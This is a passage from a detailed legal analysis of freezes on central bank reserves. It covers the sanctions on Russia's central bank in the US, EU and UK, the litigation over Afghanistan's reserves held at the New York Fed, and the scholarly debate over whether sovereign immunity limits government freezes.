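According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, the section applies when a Federal Reserve Bank holds property in the name of a foreign state that the United States recognises, or in the name of that state's central bank. If the Reserve Bank pays on the order of the person whom the Secretary has certified, the payment is "conclusively presumed to be lawful" in the Federal Reserve's text of the section, and the Reserve Bank has no further liability for the money. The New York Fed therefore has a complete defence if the central bank's former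 governor later claims the money with a valid contract and the old signature cards.

Congress added section 25B in April 1941, when Germany occupied much of Europe and a government in exile and an occupied central bank could both claim the same account. A similar provision covers insured commercial banks. Normally the procedure protects both sides, because the custodian knows whom it can safely pay.

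When two groups claim to be the government, the procedure gives the State Department a great deal of power. The department can appoint only a person whom the foreign state's representative has already named, but it chooses which representative to recognise. After the United States froze the Venezuelan central bank's assets, the State Department gave control over them to the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, as Brunk recounts, even though President Nicolás Maduro still ran the country. In the Afghan case, officials combined this procedure with an OFAC licence.

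Immunity did not prevent either outcome, because the dispute was about who had authority to act for the central bank, and the New York Fed follows the Secretary of State on that. Section 25B is of little use against a government the United States still recognises, such as Russia's, because there is no rival government to give the account to.

### The European and British bans

The European Union and the United Kingdom acted on the same day as the United States, with narrower wording. The EU banned transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and assets, and let member states grant exemptions. The UK prohibited its nationals from providing financial services to the three Russian bodies, including services relating to their reserves or assets. Ostrander considered the American ban, which covered "any transaction", the most comprehensive of the three. The difference is small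 for money already on deposit, because paying out cash and delivering bonds are transactions under the EU's rule and financial services under the UK's. A custodian in Brussels or London therefore had to refuse Russia's instructions too.

The European ban mattered most because most of the money was in Europe. At the end of 2025, about €210 billion of the Central Bank of Russia's assets were immobilised in the EU. Euroclear holds most of that amount, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

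A single member state could have ended the EU's freeze by refusing to renew it. EU sanctions need every member state's agreement, and this ban came up for renewal every six months. An American emergency must be renewed every year, but the president can do that alone.

The EU removed the weakness in December 2025 with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), which prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the central bank's assets or reserves. The regulation is based on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, rather than on sanctions law. That article allows emergency measures "appropriate to the economic situation" and requires only a qualified majority, so one government cannot block them (Mayer Brown, 2025). The 2022 ban remains in place, and the European Commission described the two measures as complementary, with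 different aims. If a member state vetoed the renewal of the 2022 ban, the regulation would still prohibit transfers.

To use Article 122, the Council had to present the freeze as economic policy. It argued that Russia would spend any recovered money on the war, which would prolong the fighting and fund more sabotage and other hostile acts in Europe, and that both would damage the EU's economy. As evidence of damage so far, it said that growth in the median member state in 2022–2023 was 1.9 percentage points a year lower than the Commission had forecast before the invasion. It also listed nine member states whose airspace had recently been violated.

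Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is foreign policy presented as economic policy, and that the Council exceeded its powers under the treaties. The conditions for ending the measure partly support this criticism, because only the last of them is purely economic: Russia must stop the war, it must pay Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and its actions must no longer pose a serious risk to the EU's economy. But a war next door does affect prices, trade and public budgets, and Article 122 does not exclude economic emergencies with a foreign cause. The Central Bank of Russia has challenged the regulation in the EU's courts.

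The regulation has no expiry date and no licensing procedure like OFAC's. The Commission must review it by 31 December 2026 and every twelve months after that, but the ban continues until the conditions for ending it are met. The Council nevertheless calls the measure temporary and reversible, and cites both qualities as reasons it is proportionate.

The Council says that the regulation does not affect who owns the assets, but what Russia holds changes as its bonds mature. When a bond at Euroclear matures, the issuer repays it in cash, and the ban prevents Euroclear from passing the cash on. In the Council's view, this cash does not belong to the Central Bank of Russia and is not a sovereign asset. The central bank has only a claim against the institution that holds the money. A long freeze can therefore gradually turn the owner of a bond portfolio into a creditor of its custodian without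 any confiscation. The regulation requires custodians to manage these cash balances separately.

Article 4 of the regulation also bars anyone in the EU from satisfying a claim by Russia, its central bank or anyone acting for them over a contract that the freeze has disrupted, including a claim for compensation. As long as the regulation is in force, no EU country may recognise or enforce a court judgment or arbitral award that they obtain in connection with the ban. Anyone who tries to enforce a claim must prove that Article 4 does not prohibit it. Courts that have to turn away a central bank's creditors under immunity laws must therefore also turn away the Russian central bank when it brings such a claim.

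The central bank can still ask a court whether a custodian's failure to perform a contract was lawful under the regulation. But if a court in Moscow ordered Euroclear to pay damages for refusing to return the reserves, under Article 4 the judgment would have no effect in Belgium. That article applies only within the EU, so the central bank could try to enforce the judgment against Euroclear's property in Russia or another country outside the EU.

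## What a freeze does to the protection from creditors

After a government freezes a central bank's deposit, creditors can still go to court for the money, but most are no more likely to collect it than before. The immunity laws continue to apply, and a creditor who got past them would also need the government's permission before the custodian could pay. American law makes an exception for people who hold judgments over terrorism, who can sometimes collect from a central bank only because the government has frozen its money. The president can also use sanctions powers to keep creditors from property that a court might have given them.

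### How a freeze can help a creditor

The exception is in section 201 of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Victims of terrorism had trouble collecting their judgments, and Congress wanted them to be able to collect from property that the government had frozen. Ostrander lists what they must show:

1. They hold a judgment against a "terrorist party", which means a terrorist, a terrorist organisation or a state that the US government has designated as a sponsor of terrorism.
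2. The judgment is for an act of terrorism, or for another act for which the FSIA denies the terrorist party immunity.
3. The property is a "blocked asset", meaning that the United States has seized or frozen it under its sanctions statutes.
4. The property belongs to the terrorist party, or to an "agency or instrumentality" of that party.
5. They are claiming only their compensatory damages, and no punitive damages.

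The government meets the third condition for creditors when it issues a blocking order. If they can show the other four, immunity no longer protects the money. Section 201 applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016) that central bank immunity does not limit it.

In the earlier example of a $2 billion account, the investor with a $500 million judgment on defaulted bonds gains nothing from the freeze, because section 201 covers only terrorism judgments. But suppose the United States has designated the same state as a sponsor of terrorism, and a bombing victim's family has a judgment against it for $100 million in compensatory damages and $300 million in punitive damages. Section 201 doesn't help the family until the freeze blocks the reserves. They can then ask a judge for the $100 million in compensatory damages.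 If they succeed, the central bank can recover at most $1.9 billion when the freeze ends.

Creditors have won against Sudan's central bank in this way. Victims of the attack on the warship USS *Cole* held a default judgment against Sudan, then a designated state sponsor of terrorism. In 2016 a federal court in New York ordered the handover of Sudanese central bank money at the New York Fed as part payment. In 2018 the court rejected the central bank's challenge to a similar order covering money at a commercial bank.

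The fourth condition was easy to meet in the Sudanese case because the terrorist party was the state that owned the central bank. In Afghanistan, the terrorist party was the Taliban, an armed group that had taken over the country from a government the United States had supported.

### Afghanistan's $7 billion

When an American-led invasion removed the Taliban from power in 2001, Afghanistan's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, had $90,000 in foreign reserves. By June 2021 it had more than $10 billion in assets, mostly from international donors, and kept about $7 billion of that at the New York Fed, according to the Second Circuit's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2025).

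The Taliban captured Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the US Treasury blocked the Afghan central bank's money in New York the same day. The bank's acting governor and many other senior officials fled or went into hiding. On 23 August the Taliban appointed a new acting governor, reportedly a loyalist. They also appear to have appointed two deputy governors whom OFAC had designated as terrorists. The Taliban demanded the $7 billion held in New York, and the United States refused.

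Two groups of terrorism victims also wanted the money. One group, mostly victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks, already held judgments against the Taliban, which had sheltered al-Qaeda. The other group, victims of al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, sued the Taliban only in March 2022 and asked the court to attach the money while their case was pending.

On 11 February 2022 President Biden formally blocked the American assets of Afghanistan's central bank by executive order and had them moved into a single account at the New York Fed. He acknowledged in the order that creditors were already trying to attach the money. He declared a national emergency over the country's humanitarian crisis and the risk of economic collapse, the kind of crisis in which a country would normally use its reserves.

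OFAC issued a licence the same day for $3.5 billion, about half of the money. The representatives who were certified under section 25B later moved this half to Switzerland.

The licence also put that half beyond the creditors' reach. TRIA covers only blocked assets, and the Second Circuit had decided in 2007 that property is blocked only if the government prohibits transfers of every kind. Ostrander explains that property under an OFAC licence does not fit this definition. The victims could therefore no longer meet TRIA's third condition. The $3.5 billion was still frozen in the ordinary sense, since the Taliban's appointees could not withdraw any of it, and even the Second Circuit later called the account holding it "blocked".

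The executive can therefore use a licence to decide how much of a frozen deposit terrorism victims may pursue. The wording of the original order might matter too. The American ban on dealing with Russia's central bank is formally less than a full block, so a terrorism victim who wanted Russian reserves might first have to argue that the reserves count as "blocked". The victim would also need a judgment against a terrorist party that owned or controlled the bank.

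### The district court rulings of February 2023

The creditors could now seek only the $3.5 billion still in New York. On 21 February 2023, George Daniels, the trial judge in the September 11 cases, refused to give it to them for two reasons.

The first reason was that TRIA removes a central bank's immunity from execution but not its jurisdictional immunity, so the court had no power over the bank. The second was that, to award the money, the judge would have had to find that the Taliban controlled Afghanistan's central bank, which would imply that the Taliban was Afghanistan's government. Under the US Constitution, only the executive can decide which foreign governments to recognise.

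Three days later another judge, Valerie Caproni, cancelled an emergency attachment that the court had granted the embassy victims in March 2022 without first hearing the other side. She did so because the funds of a country's central bank are immune from attachment.

Caproni had raised the special immunity for central banks on the court's own initiative. The embassy victims objected on appeal, but the Second Circuit held that judges may raise it themselves even when the parties dispute whether the property belongs to a foreign state. This helps a central bank like Afghanistan's, which may have nobody who can claim its immunity in court because its former managers have fled and the United States does not recognise the new ones.

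### The Second Circuit's two answers

The Second Circuit decided both appeals on 26 August 2025. It first held that the FSIA made the central bank immune from attachment. The embassy victims had argued that Afghanistan no longer qualified as a state, and that the bank was too independent to be a state agency. The court replied that the United States still recognises Afghanistan as a state, although it recognises no government there. It also found that the bank's independence did not matter, because Afghan law gives the state all of the bank's capital.

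The bank was therefore immune under section 1609, the general rule for state property. None of the exceptions to that rule applied, so the court did not need to rely on the special protection for central banks in section 1611. The embassy victims could not use TRIA to get around this immunity, because they did not yet have a judgment.

The September 11 victims did have judgments, so the second question was whether TRIA let them collect from the account. The court held that it did not, but for a different reason than Daniels. In its view, TRIA overrides both of a central bank's immunities. The court avoided the constitutional question and decided the case on TRIA's fourth condition.

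TRIA does not define "agency or instrumentality", and the FSIA's definition does not apply to it. The Second Circuit adopted a broader definition in 2016, under which an organisation qualifies if a terrorist party uses it to carry out a material function, if it provides material services to that party, or if the party owns, controls or directs it. The judges saw "little question" that the Taliban had gained practical control of the central bank. The victims would therefore probably have won if the court had considered the bank's status when they asked for the money.

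The court considered whether the bank was the Taliban's agency on the day of the freeze. It reasoned that a bank cannot use frozen money to help terrorists, so if terrorists take over the bank after the freeze, the money has never been available to help them and it makes little sense to call it theirs. On the day of the freeze, 15 August 2021, the Taliban had only just reached Kabul, and it did not install its own governor at the bank until eight days later. The bank was not yet the Taliban's agency, so TRIA did not apply.

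TRIA does not specify a date, so the judges had to choose one. Their choice fits the law's aim of making terrorists pay, since money frozen before the Taliban took over the bank came from donors and belonged to the Afghan state. The choice also means a central bank's protection can depend on how quickly the Treasury acts. If the Treasury had waited until September, the victims would have had a much stronger claim to the same money.

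The choice of 15 August also depended on the fact that the parties did not dispute that the freeze began that day. By the time Biden issued his formal order in February 2022, Taliban appointees had been running the bank for almost six months.

### The rehearing vote and the Supreme Court

The creditors asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case. It refused on 19 March 2026, with five judges dissenting, according to the order in *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026). Richard Sullivan wrote for four of them and Steven Menashi wrote separately.

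TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026), a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, describes Sullivan's and Menashi's arguments. Sullivan considers Afghanistan a "failed state" that the FSIA does not protect. This rule would be dangerous for other countries, because a state could lose protection for its reserves just when its government had collapsed and could not defend them. Menashi argues that the central bank stopped being an organ of the Afghan state because the Taliban installed its own officers and barred women from working there.

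TLB objects that Menashi's approach would lead courts to examine party politics and working conditions at foreign central banks. Central banks are often meant to be independent of their governments, so weak state control is a poor reason to deny them immunity. Menashi also doesn't answer the panel's point about ownership, since replacing a bank's managers does not change who owns its capital. The post criticizes every opinion in the litigation but concludes that the creditors rightly lost.

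In June 2026 Havlish (2026) and the other creditors asked the Supreme Court for more time to prepare a petition, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave them until 31 August (Supreme Court, *No. 25A1393*, 2026). In October the attorneys general of 30 American states asked the Court to review the case (Ariana News, *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims*, 2026).

Residents of those states are among the people who won about $17 billion in judgments against the Taliban, according to NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Iowa Leading Coalition of States* (2026). The attorneys general argue that Congress made terrorists' frozen assets available to victims whether or not the Taliban had taken over the country when the freeze began. If the Supreme Court took the case and agreed with them, the central bank could lose all $3.5 billion, and the victims would still be owed most of the $17 billion.

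### What the Afghan central bank won

The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, welcomed the August 2025 decision and said that the reserves remained the property of the Afghan state and its people (*Justice Initiative Welcomes U.S. Appeals Court Decision*, 2025). But the central bank still could not spend them because the government's freeze continued. The judges had decided only that the creditors could not have the money.

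The half in Switzerland is hardly more useful to the bank. The fund there had grown to $3.94 billion by the end of 2024, but a month later it had paid nothing to any organisation on Afghanistan's behalf, according to a US government auditor cited by the Second Circuit. The United States accepts that this money belongs to the central bank and expects to return it eventually. But first the bank must show that it is free of political interference and has adequate controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, complete an outside assessment of its needs, and accept an independent monitor.

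The executive set these conditions, and immunity gives the bank no way to challenge them. A central bank under Taliban control is unlikely to meet the first condition soon.

### Orders that keep creditors out

During the Iranian hostage crisis, the executive used its sanctions powers to block creditors as well as Iran. Over about fourteen months, it barred creditors from Iran's frozen property, gave them partial access by licence, and then barred them again, while the immunity statute stayed the same.

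A president can also shield foreign property from creditors without freezing it. In May 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13303. It voided attachments, judgments and other judicial process against the Development Fund for Iraq, which received the country's oil revenue, and gave similar protection to Iraqi oil and its proceeds. Saddam Hussein's government had left large debts, and selling oil is a commercial activity, so creditors could otherwise have argued that the proceeds fell within an exception to immunity. The order prevented them from seizing the money while the fund kept paying for reconstruction.

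For Iraq, this protection was better than a freeze, and in one respect better than ordinary immunity, since creditors could not defeat it by showing that the money was in commercial use. But a president could withdraw it alone, whereas Congress would have to pass a law to remove the immunity in the ordinary statute. President Obama ended the protection with another executive order in May 2014, and Iraq then had to rely on that statute.

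## Whether international law extends immunity to government freezes

Since the immunity statutes do not restrain the host government, any immunity from a freeze must come from customary international law. Supporters of such immunity must show that states generally refrain from freezing each other's reserves, and that they do so because they feel legally bound. Scholars disagree about whether the evidence shows this.

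The answer affects what a government needs before it can lawfully freeze a central bank's deposits. If immunity restrains only courts, a freeze does not breach it, whatever the government's reasons. If immunity also restrains governments, a freeze needs a legal excuse, usually that the other state broke international law first. Russia's position is weak under either rule because it invaded a neighbour. The question matters much more to a country that merely has a political dispute with the state holding its deposits, since the usual excuse would not apply.

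### Courts only, or any constraint

Brunk thinks immunity limits only judicial power. Tom Ruys, another international lawyer, reaches the same conclusion because a sanctions freeze has no connection to legal proceedings. Robert Jennings and Arthur Watts supported this view earlier in a standard treatise, where they wrote that a state's property abroad has no general exemption from government action, and that the host state may restrict how the owner deals with it.

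Jean-Marc Thouvenin and Victor Grandaubert start from the sovereign equality of states, the principle that no state has authority over another. They conclude that immunity covers any measure of constraint that infringes a foreign state's sovereignty, whether a judge, a minister or a legislature imposes it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has held that state immunity derives from sovereign equality. It would also be odd if immunity protected a central bank from a judge, who must hear both sides, but not from a minister, who can act without doing so.

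The *European Journal of International Law* published two opposing articles about the freeze on Russia's reserves. *Legal* (Moiseienko, 2023) defends the freeze, while *Illegal, Unless* (van der Horst, 2023) argues that it breached Russia's immunity unless another rule excused it.

Moiseienko thinks much depends on why state property is immune from execution, which courts and scholars have never clearly explained. If the purpose is to reduce friction between states, it makes little sense to bind courts but not the executive, since a president's freeze of a country's reserves causes at least as much friction as a bondholder's lawsuit. If the purpose is instead to spare states the indignity of having another country's judges exercise authority over them, a freeze imposed without a court falls outside the rule. Letzler (2024) favours this second kind of explanation in *Dignity and Embarrassment*,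 arguing that immunity grew out of concerns about dignity and embarrassment as well as equality, and that this helps explain why freezes are compatible with it.

Ruys objects that rules inspired by a principle need not reach as far as the principle does. Brunk adds that sovereign equality is too vague to establish immunity from freezes, because it might equally forbid trade embargoes. Sovereign equality also includes the idea that states are bound by what they have agreed to, and few have agreed to extend immunity to freezes. Van der Horst replies that he is not equating immunity with sovereign equality, only deriving from it both immunity from courts and a wider immunity from constraint. That answers Ruys, but it doesn't show that states recognize the wider immunity in practice. Thouvenin and Grandaubert acknowledge that there is little practice to support their position.

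Van der Horst also relies on two ICJ judgments. The first, from 2002, concerned an arrest warrant that Belgium had issued for the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The warrant did not bind anyone in Congo, but the ICJ held that merely issuing it violated the minister's protection. In the second, a 2008 case between Djibouti and France, the ICJ asked whether a head of state had faced "a constraining act of authority". Van der Horst argues by analogy that a freeze constrains Russia by stopping it from running its monetary policy, even though the freeze binds only custodians in the host state.

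The analogy is weak. As Moiseienko points out, both judgments mention inviolability alongside immunity. Inviolability protects ministers and heads of state from every branch of a foreign government, but state property outside an embassy does not normally have it. The disputed order in both cases also came from an investigating judge, so neither case shows what a finance ministry may do.

### What the drafters of the UN Convention left open

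The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the 2004 Convention, was divided on this question early in its work. Some members thought that immunity could also protect states from executive and legislative power, while others saw little or no evidence for this in what states did. Under the Commission's 1991 commentary, the draft protects property only against measures linked to a judicial proceeding.

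Brunk reads that limit as reflecting what immunity is, while Thouvenin reads it as reflecting only what the treaty covers, since the preamble leaves other matters to customary international law. According to an official report on the European Convention on State Immunity, a 1972 treaty in force among eight states, that treaty also does not deal with how administrative authorities treat foreign states.

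Van der Horst also cites a broader passage in the commentary, where the Commission reasons that the "authorities" of one state cannot take measures of execution or coercion against another's property because no sovereign state can exercise power over its equal. This passage is weak support for a separate rule about governments. Read alone, it would cover a finance ministry, but the Commission was explaining articles that it had expressly tied to court proceedings. The commentary mainly shows that the drafters did not settle the matter.

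### Protests, silence and a leaked paper

Brunk argues that states' behaviour confirms the narrow rule. The European Union froze the assets of the Iranian and Syrian central banks, and Japan froze an estimated $33 billion of Russian reserves, apparently without any protest based on immunity. If immunity covered such freezes, many governments would be openly violating it.

She acknowledges that Iran has protested, but reads its complaints as objections to American courts paying its money to creditors. But in 2012 President Obama issued an executive order blocking the property of Iran's government and central bank, and Iran soon objected to the blocking itself. It told the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, an intergovernmental body that then had 48 members, that the blocking violated the immunity of states and their property. The organisation adopted a resolution condemning sanctions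 on state organs "like Central Banks" as violations of immunity, and repeated it at its next two annual meetings.

Iran protested again in 2016, after the US Supreme Court let terrorism victims collect from Iran's central bank. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 states, supported Iran and condemned the United States for unlawfully holding foreign assets as well as for allowing the lawsuits.

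These statements are the best evidence for a wide immunity, and they show that Brunk understates the opposition. But they are far from general agreement. Iran was defending its own money, and governments often join group resolutions without endorsing every legal claim in them. And when Iran's central bank challenged the EU's freeze in the EU's courts, it did not argue immunity, although it could have done so with little downside.

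Other protests are vaguer. Venezuela's foreign minister mentioned immunity once, in a statement mainly accusing the United States of crimes against humanity. China called the freeze of Afghanistan's reserves "akin to banditry" but did not say which rule it broke. Russia took about six months to expressly invoke immunity. When the UN General Assembly debated reparations for Ukraine in 2022, the United Arab Emirates and Sri Lanka both raised immunity, but they were worried about what the resolution might lead to, including the use of Russian assets to pay for damage, and opposition to confiscation is poor evidence of a rule against freezing.

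Moiseienko gives weight to the silence of states that had no stake in these disputes, none of which, he says, expressed concern that the freezes breached immunity. Silence can count as acceptance if a state was in a position to react. Few governments comment on every freeze of another state's money, but they almost certainly knew about the freeze of Russia's reserves.

The governments that impose freezes have not publicly claimed that immunity restrains only courts, either. The EU says that its sanctions comply with international law, but does not explain how that applies to immunity. According to a leaked paper from an EU working party on frozen assets, immunity does not prohibit administrative measures that are proportionate, temporary, reversible and not confiscatory. The drafters would not have needed those conditions if they thought that immunity restrained only courts. However, officials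 often prepare fallback arguments, and a paper that the EU never published cannot show what its members accept as law.

The ICJ might have answered this question in Timor-Leste's case against Australia, but the two countries settled before the judges ruled on the point. Timor-Leste sued after Australian officials seized documents that Timor-Leste said belonged to it, and argued that immunity protected state property from such seizures. Australia replied in writing in 2014 that the rule Timor-Leste wanted already existed as diplomatic inviolability, and that it covered only diplomatic property.

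### Janig's rule with an exception

Philipp Janig examined this practice in 2025 and concluded that customary law protects state property from executive measures, but less strongly than from courts. In *Recent Scholarship on Sovereign Immunity from Executive Measures* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2025), Brunk praised his survey of state practice but kept her own view.

Some of Janig's evidence comes from disputes unrelated to sanctions. In New Zealand, a commissioner investigating tax fraud demanded documents belonging to the Cook Islands. The appeal judges rejected the immunity claim for several reasons, but they did not say that immunity was irrelevant because the commissioner was not a court. In Vienna, the transport agency wanted to run an underground line under a foreign state's diplomatic building. Austria's foreign ministry advised that the agency could start expropriation proceedings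 before an administrative authority but could not enforce the result. The authority therefore had to wait for a negotiated settlement.

Both examples show officials taking immunity seriously outside a courtroom. But a commissioner who compels evidence and an authority that decides a property claim both act more like judges than a treasury official issuing a sanctions order does. Spain's 2015 immunity law is evidence that foreign states' immunity does not extend to government freezes. It expressly protects the property of international organisations from executive, administrative, judicial and legislative measures, but it has no equivalent clause for foreign states.

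Janig's public policy exception lets a government constrain a foreign state's property to prevent crimes, investigate crimes against itself or avert other threats to public safety. The particular property must be sufficiently connected to the threat, and the measure must end when the threat does. A government could therefore freeze Russia's reserves if Russia was likely to spend them on the war. It would have more trouble defending a freeze meant only to pressure a government it disliked.

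This rule matches government practice better than a complete ban on freezes does, and it resembles the position in the leaked EU paper. Its legal basis is weaker. Janig relies partly on cases about inviolability, reasoning that whatever a government may do to an inviolable person or thing, it may also do to one that is only immune. For example, the ICJ accepted in the Tehran hostages case that police may briefly arrest a diplomat to stop an assault. Police also sometimes take a suspect's passport, which usually belongs to the state that issued it. Immobilising hundreds of billions of euros for years is a far more drastic measure than either of these.

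### Who has to prove the rule

Much of the disagreement is about which side has to prove its case, because international law has two possible starting points. One is territorial sovereignty, under which a state controls property in its territory unless a rule limits that control. The other is a general exemption, under which a state is free from other states' authority unless there is a rule to the contrary.

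When the evidence is this scattered, whichever state has to prove a rule will probably lose. If the default is that Japan controls assets in its territory, Russia has to show that states have accepted an immunity from freezes, and the silence over Japan's freeze is no evidence of that. If the default is that Russia's assets are exempt, Japan has to show that states have accepted an exception for freezes, and the same silence doesn't obviously help Japan either.

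The ICJ has endorsed both starting points. In its 2012 judgment in a case between Germany and Italy, it described exceptions to immunity as departures from sovereign equality, but also said that immunity may depart from territorial sovereignty. It also described immunity as a set of procedural rules about whether courts may exercise jurisdiction. That description supports Brunk's view, although the dispute was about Italian courts and the judges had no reason to consider anything else.

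Territorial sovereignty seems the better starting point for a bank deposit. A deposit exists only under the host state's law, which defines what its owner can demand, and foreign states must generally obey local law when they own property abroad. They also have no general right under international law to own property there. On this view, a rule against freezes has to be proved, and the protests by Iran and its supporters don't prove one, given that more than 30 states froze Russia's reserves.

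Moiseienko also leans towards the narrow view but calls the question finely balanced. He thinks it would take "a brave legal counsel" to defend a freeze on that ground alone.

### From freezing to confiscation

The positions differ in where they draw the line between what a government may and may not do:

| | Freezing reserves | Confiscating reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Brunk | Immunity does not apply | Breaches immunity if a court, or an agency acting like one, takes part |
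| Thouvenin and Grandaubert; van der Horst | Breaches immunity unless another rule excuses it | Also breaches immunity, and is harder to excuse |
| Janig | Allowed if temporary and preventive | Breaches immunity, so it needs another legal justification |
| Moiseienko | Probably outside immunity; in Russia's case, lawful even if it is not | Raises difficult questions because it may be permanent |

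Some measures also fall between a freeze and a confiscation. In May 2024 the EU imposed a 99.7% levy on the net profits that Euroclear and similar depositories earned from holding Russia's immobilised assets. Janig thinks immunity does not protect these profits, because the central bank does not appear to own them. Hungary challenged the June 2024 decision that gave the first instalment of the levy to Ukraine's armed forces. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), Hungary objected to the voting procedure, which had excluded it.

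Governments have also considered investing the reserves and using the returns. Janig thinks this would probably be unlawful, even if Russia eventually got the original sum back, because the host state would be deciding how to use another state's property. In December 2025, after Belgium objected to using the assets directly, EU leaders agreed on a joint loan to Ukraine instead, according to Belga News Agency's *Russian central bank challenges indefinite asset freeze before EU court*.

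Brunk thinks it matters how a government confiscates assets, as well as whether it does. Canada's law on seizing Russian state assets apparently requires a judge to order the forfeiture, so in her view it involves immunity. The 2024 American law instead lets the president seize the assets and transfer them to a fund for Ukraine.

Immunity may apply to a government freeze even when no court is involved, because an agency can act like a court. The Convention defines a court by its judicial functions, and the International Law Commission noted that administrative bodies sometimes exercise those functions. Brunk suggests that changing who owns property could be a judicial function even when an agency does it.

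In the earlier example, a foreign central bank kept $2 billion in New York. Suppose Congress creates a Treasury panel to hear claims from people the foreign state has injured, decide how much each is owed, and pay them a total of $500 million from the account. The panel decides disputes between parties and enforces the results, so immunity would apply even if Congress called it an agency. But if Congress transferred the whole $2 billion to the US government, Brunk's rule might not apply. The central bank would then have a weaker claim to immunity, even though it would lose four times as much and get no hearing.

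Brunk admits that her distinction can look formal and unstable, but replies that most legal categories have unclear edges and that the hard cases have been mostly theoretical. Her reply is fair for freezes but less convincing for confiscation, where her distinction gives governments a reason to bypass the judge who might have protected the owner.

An ordinary freeze is much easier to classify as non-judicial. The Commission's definition of judicial functions describes work connected with legal proceedings. Letzler notes that it includes deciding "questions of law and of fact", which sanctions officials do in a loose sense, outside such proceedings, when they determine that a bank belongs to a foreign government. A court's freezing order also binds a particular owner in a particular case, whereas sanctions bind everyone under the host state's jurisdiction who might deal with that owner. Moiseienko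 counts 15 sanctions programmes run by the UN Security Council in 2023, besides those of individual governments, and finds no authority for treating any of this work as quasi-judicial.

### Countermeasures as a defence

Even if a freeze breaches immunity, it may be lawful as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law excuses because it responds to another state's breach of its obligations. Under the conditions the International Law Commission set out in 2001, a countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state comply, be proportionate, and, as far as possible, allow the state taking it to resume its own obligations later. That state should normally give notice and offer to negotiate. It may not suspend diplomatic inviolability or basic human rights, but the Commission's list of exclusions does not mention state immunity.

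A freeze meets most of these conditions more easily than confiscation does, because a government can lift it. Moiseienko considers the freeze clearly proportionate to Russia's war of aggression. Advance notice would have defeated its purpose, and the Commission allowed for urgent measures when a state might otherwise withdraw its money from foreign banks.

The harder problem is that the countries holding the reserves were not the one Russia invaded. The Commission did not decide whether states other than the direct victim may take countermeasures. Moiseienko argues that they may when the broken obligation is owed to every state, as the ban on aggression is. Critics fear that powerful states would abuse such a right. There is also little clear state practice, partly because governments avoid calling their sanctions countermeasures, which would imply that the sanctions were otherwise unlawful.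 According to Brunk, no state appears to have explicitly denied central bank immunity on this ground.

Moiseienko answers the concern about abuse by arguing that powerful states would also benefit if nobody outside Ukraine could respond to an invasion. This is persuasive for a war that most governments have condemned, but less so when a small country is accused of a disputed breach, because the government holding its money would make the first judgment about whether the breach had occurred.

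Countermeasures might also stop justifying the freeze before the West is ready to return the money. Russia could end its aggression by withdrawing from Ukraine but refuse to pay the reparations it owes. Brunk doubts that the duty to pay is owed to every state. If it isn't, only Ukraine could take countermeasures over the refusal, and Ukraine does not hold the reserves. Moiseienko thinks, on balance, that other states may keep the assets frozen until Russia pays. The EU's 2025 regulation makes release conditional on reparations, so if immunity applies to freezes, the regulation's legality depends on this point. Janig's public policy exception would cover such a freeze only if Russia was still likely to use the money unlawfully.

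Afghanistan shows why it matters whether a freeze must be justified as a countermeasure. Brunk argues that paying Afghan reserves to terrorism victims could not be a countermeasure, because the United States would be acting against the Taliban, which it does not recognise as Afghanistan's government. The same objection would apply to the freeze if immunity covered freezes, and the US government might then have to rely on its power to decide who represents Afghanistan. Under Brunk's narrow rule, immunity does not cover freezes, so the law of immunity does not require the government to justify this one.

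In *When Finance Becomes a Weapon*, Franchini (2025) takes a stricter view than Brunk or Moiseienko. He concludes that most central bank sanctions can be lawful only as countermeasures, and only in exceptional circumstances, because they harm a country's whole economy. He also shows that non-Western governments use them. The Arab League has imposed measures on Syria's central bank, and the West African bloc ECOWAS has frozen central bank assets of Mali and Niger. These are weaker precedents for freezing a non-member's assets, because an organisation that sanctions its own member can cite rules the member accepted when it joined.

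### The Bank of Russia's cases in Luxembourg

Russia's central bank has taken the question to court, asking the EU's General Court in Luxembourg on 27 February 2026 to annul the December 2025 regulation, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). The Austrian Parliament's record of an EU Council document, *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case T-150/26* (2026), confirms the parties, the case number and the regulation under challenge. It also lists a separate case by Hungary, C-186/26, against the same regulation.

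The bank's arguments come from its own statement of 3 March, not from that record. In the statement, it pleads the immunity of states and their central banks under international and EU law, as Kyiv Post's *Bank of Russia Challenges EU Sovereign Asset Freeze in EU Court* reports. It also claims violations of its property rights and its access to justice. The bank's full application was still unpublished when Global Sanctions described the case on 4 March, so it is not clear how the bank answers the objection that immunity applies only to courts.

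The EU's judges could rule on that objection. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a party may sometimes rely on customary international law to challenge an EU act. The custom must be able to cast doubt on the EU's power to adopt the act, and the act must affect the party's rights under EU law. The judges could also annul the regulation without ruling on immunity, if they accepted the bank's separate argument that the regulation is really a sanction and needed a unanimous vote. The separate ban from 2022 would still keep the assets frozen for as long as the member states renewed it.

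The bank also argues that making release depend on compensation turns a "temporary" measure into an indefinite one, according to JURIST's *Bank of Russia challenges European Commission over frozen assets*. This argument matters for every theory that accepts freezes because they are temporary. The Council can reply that Russia could end the freeze by meeting the conditions. But if Russia never does, its central bank may never use the money again, and the freeze would differ from a confiscation mostly in who holds title.

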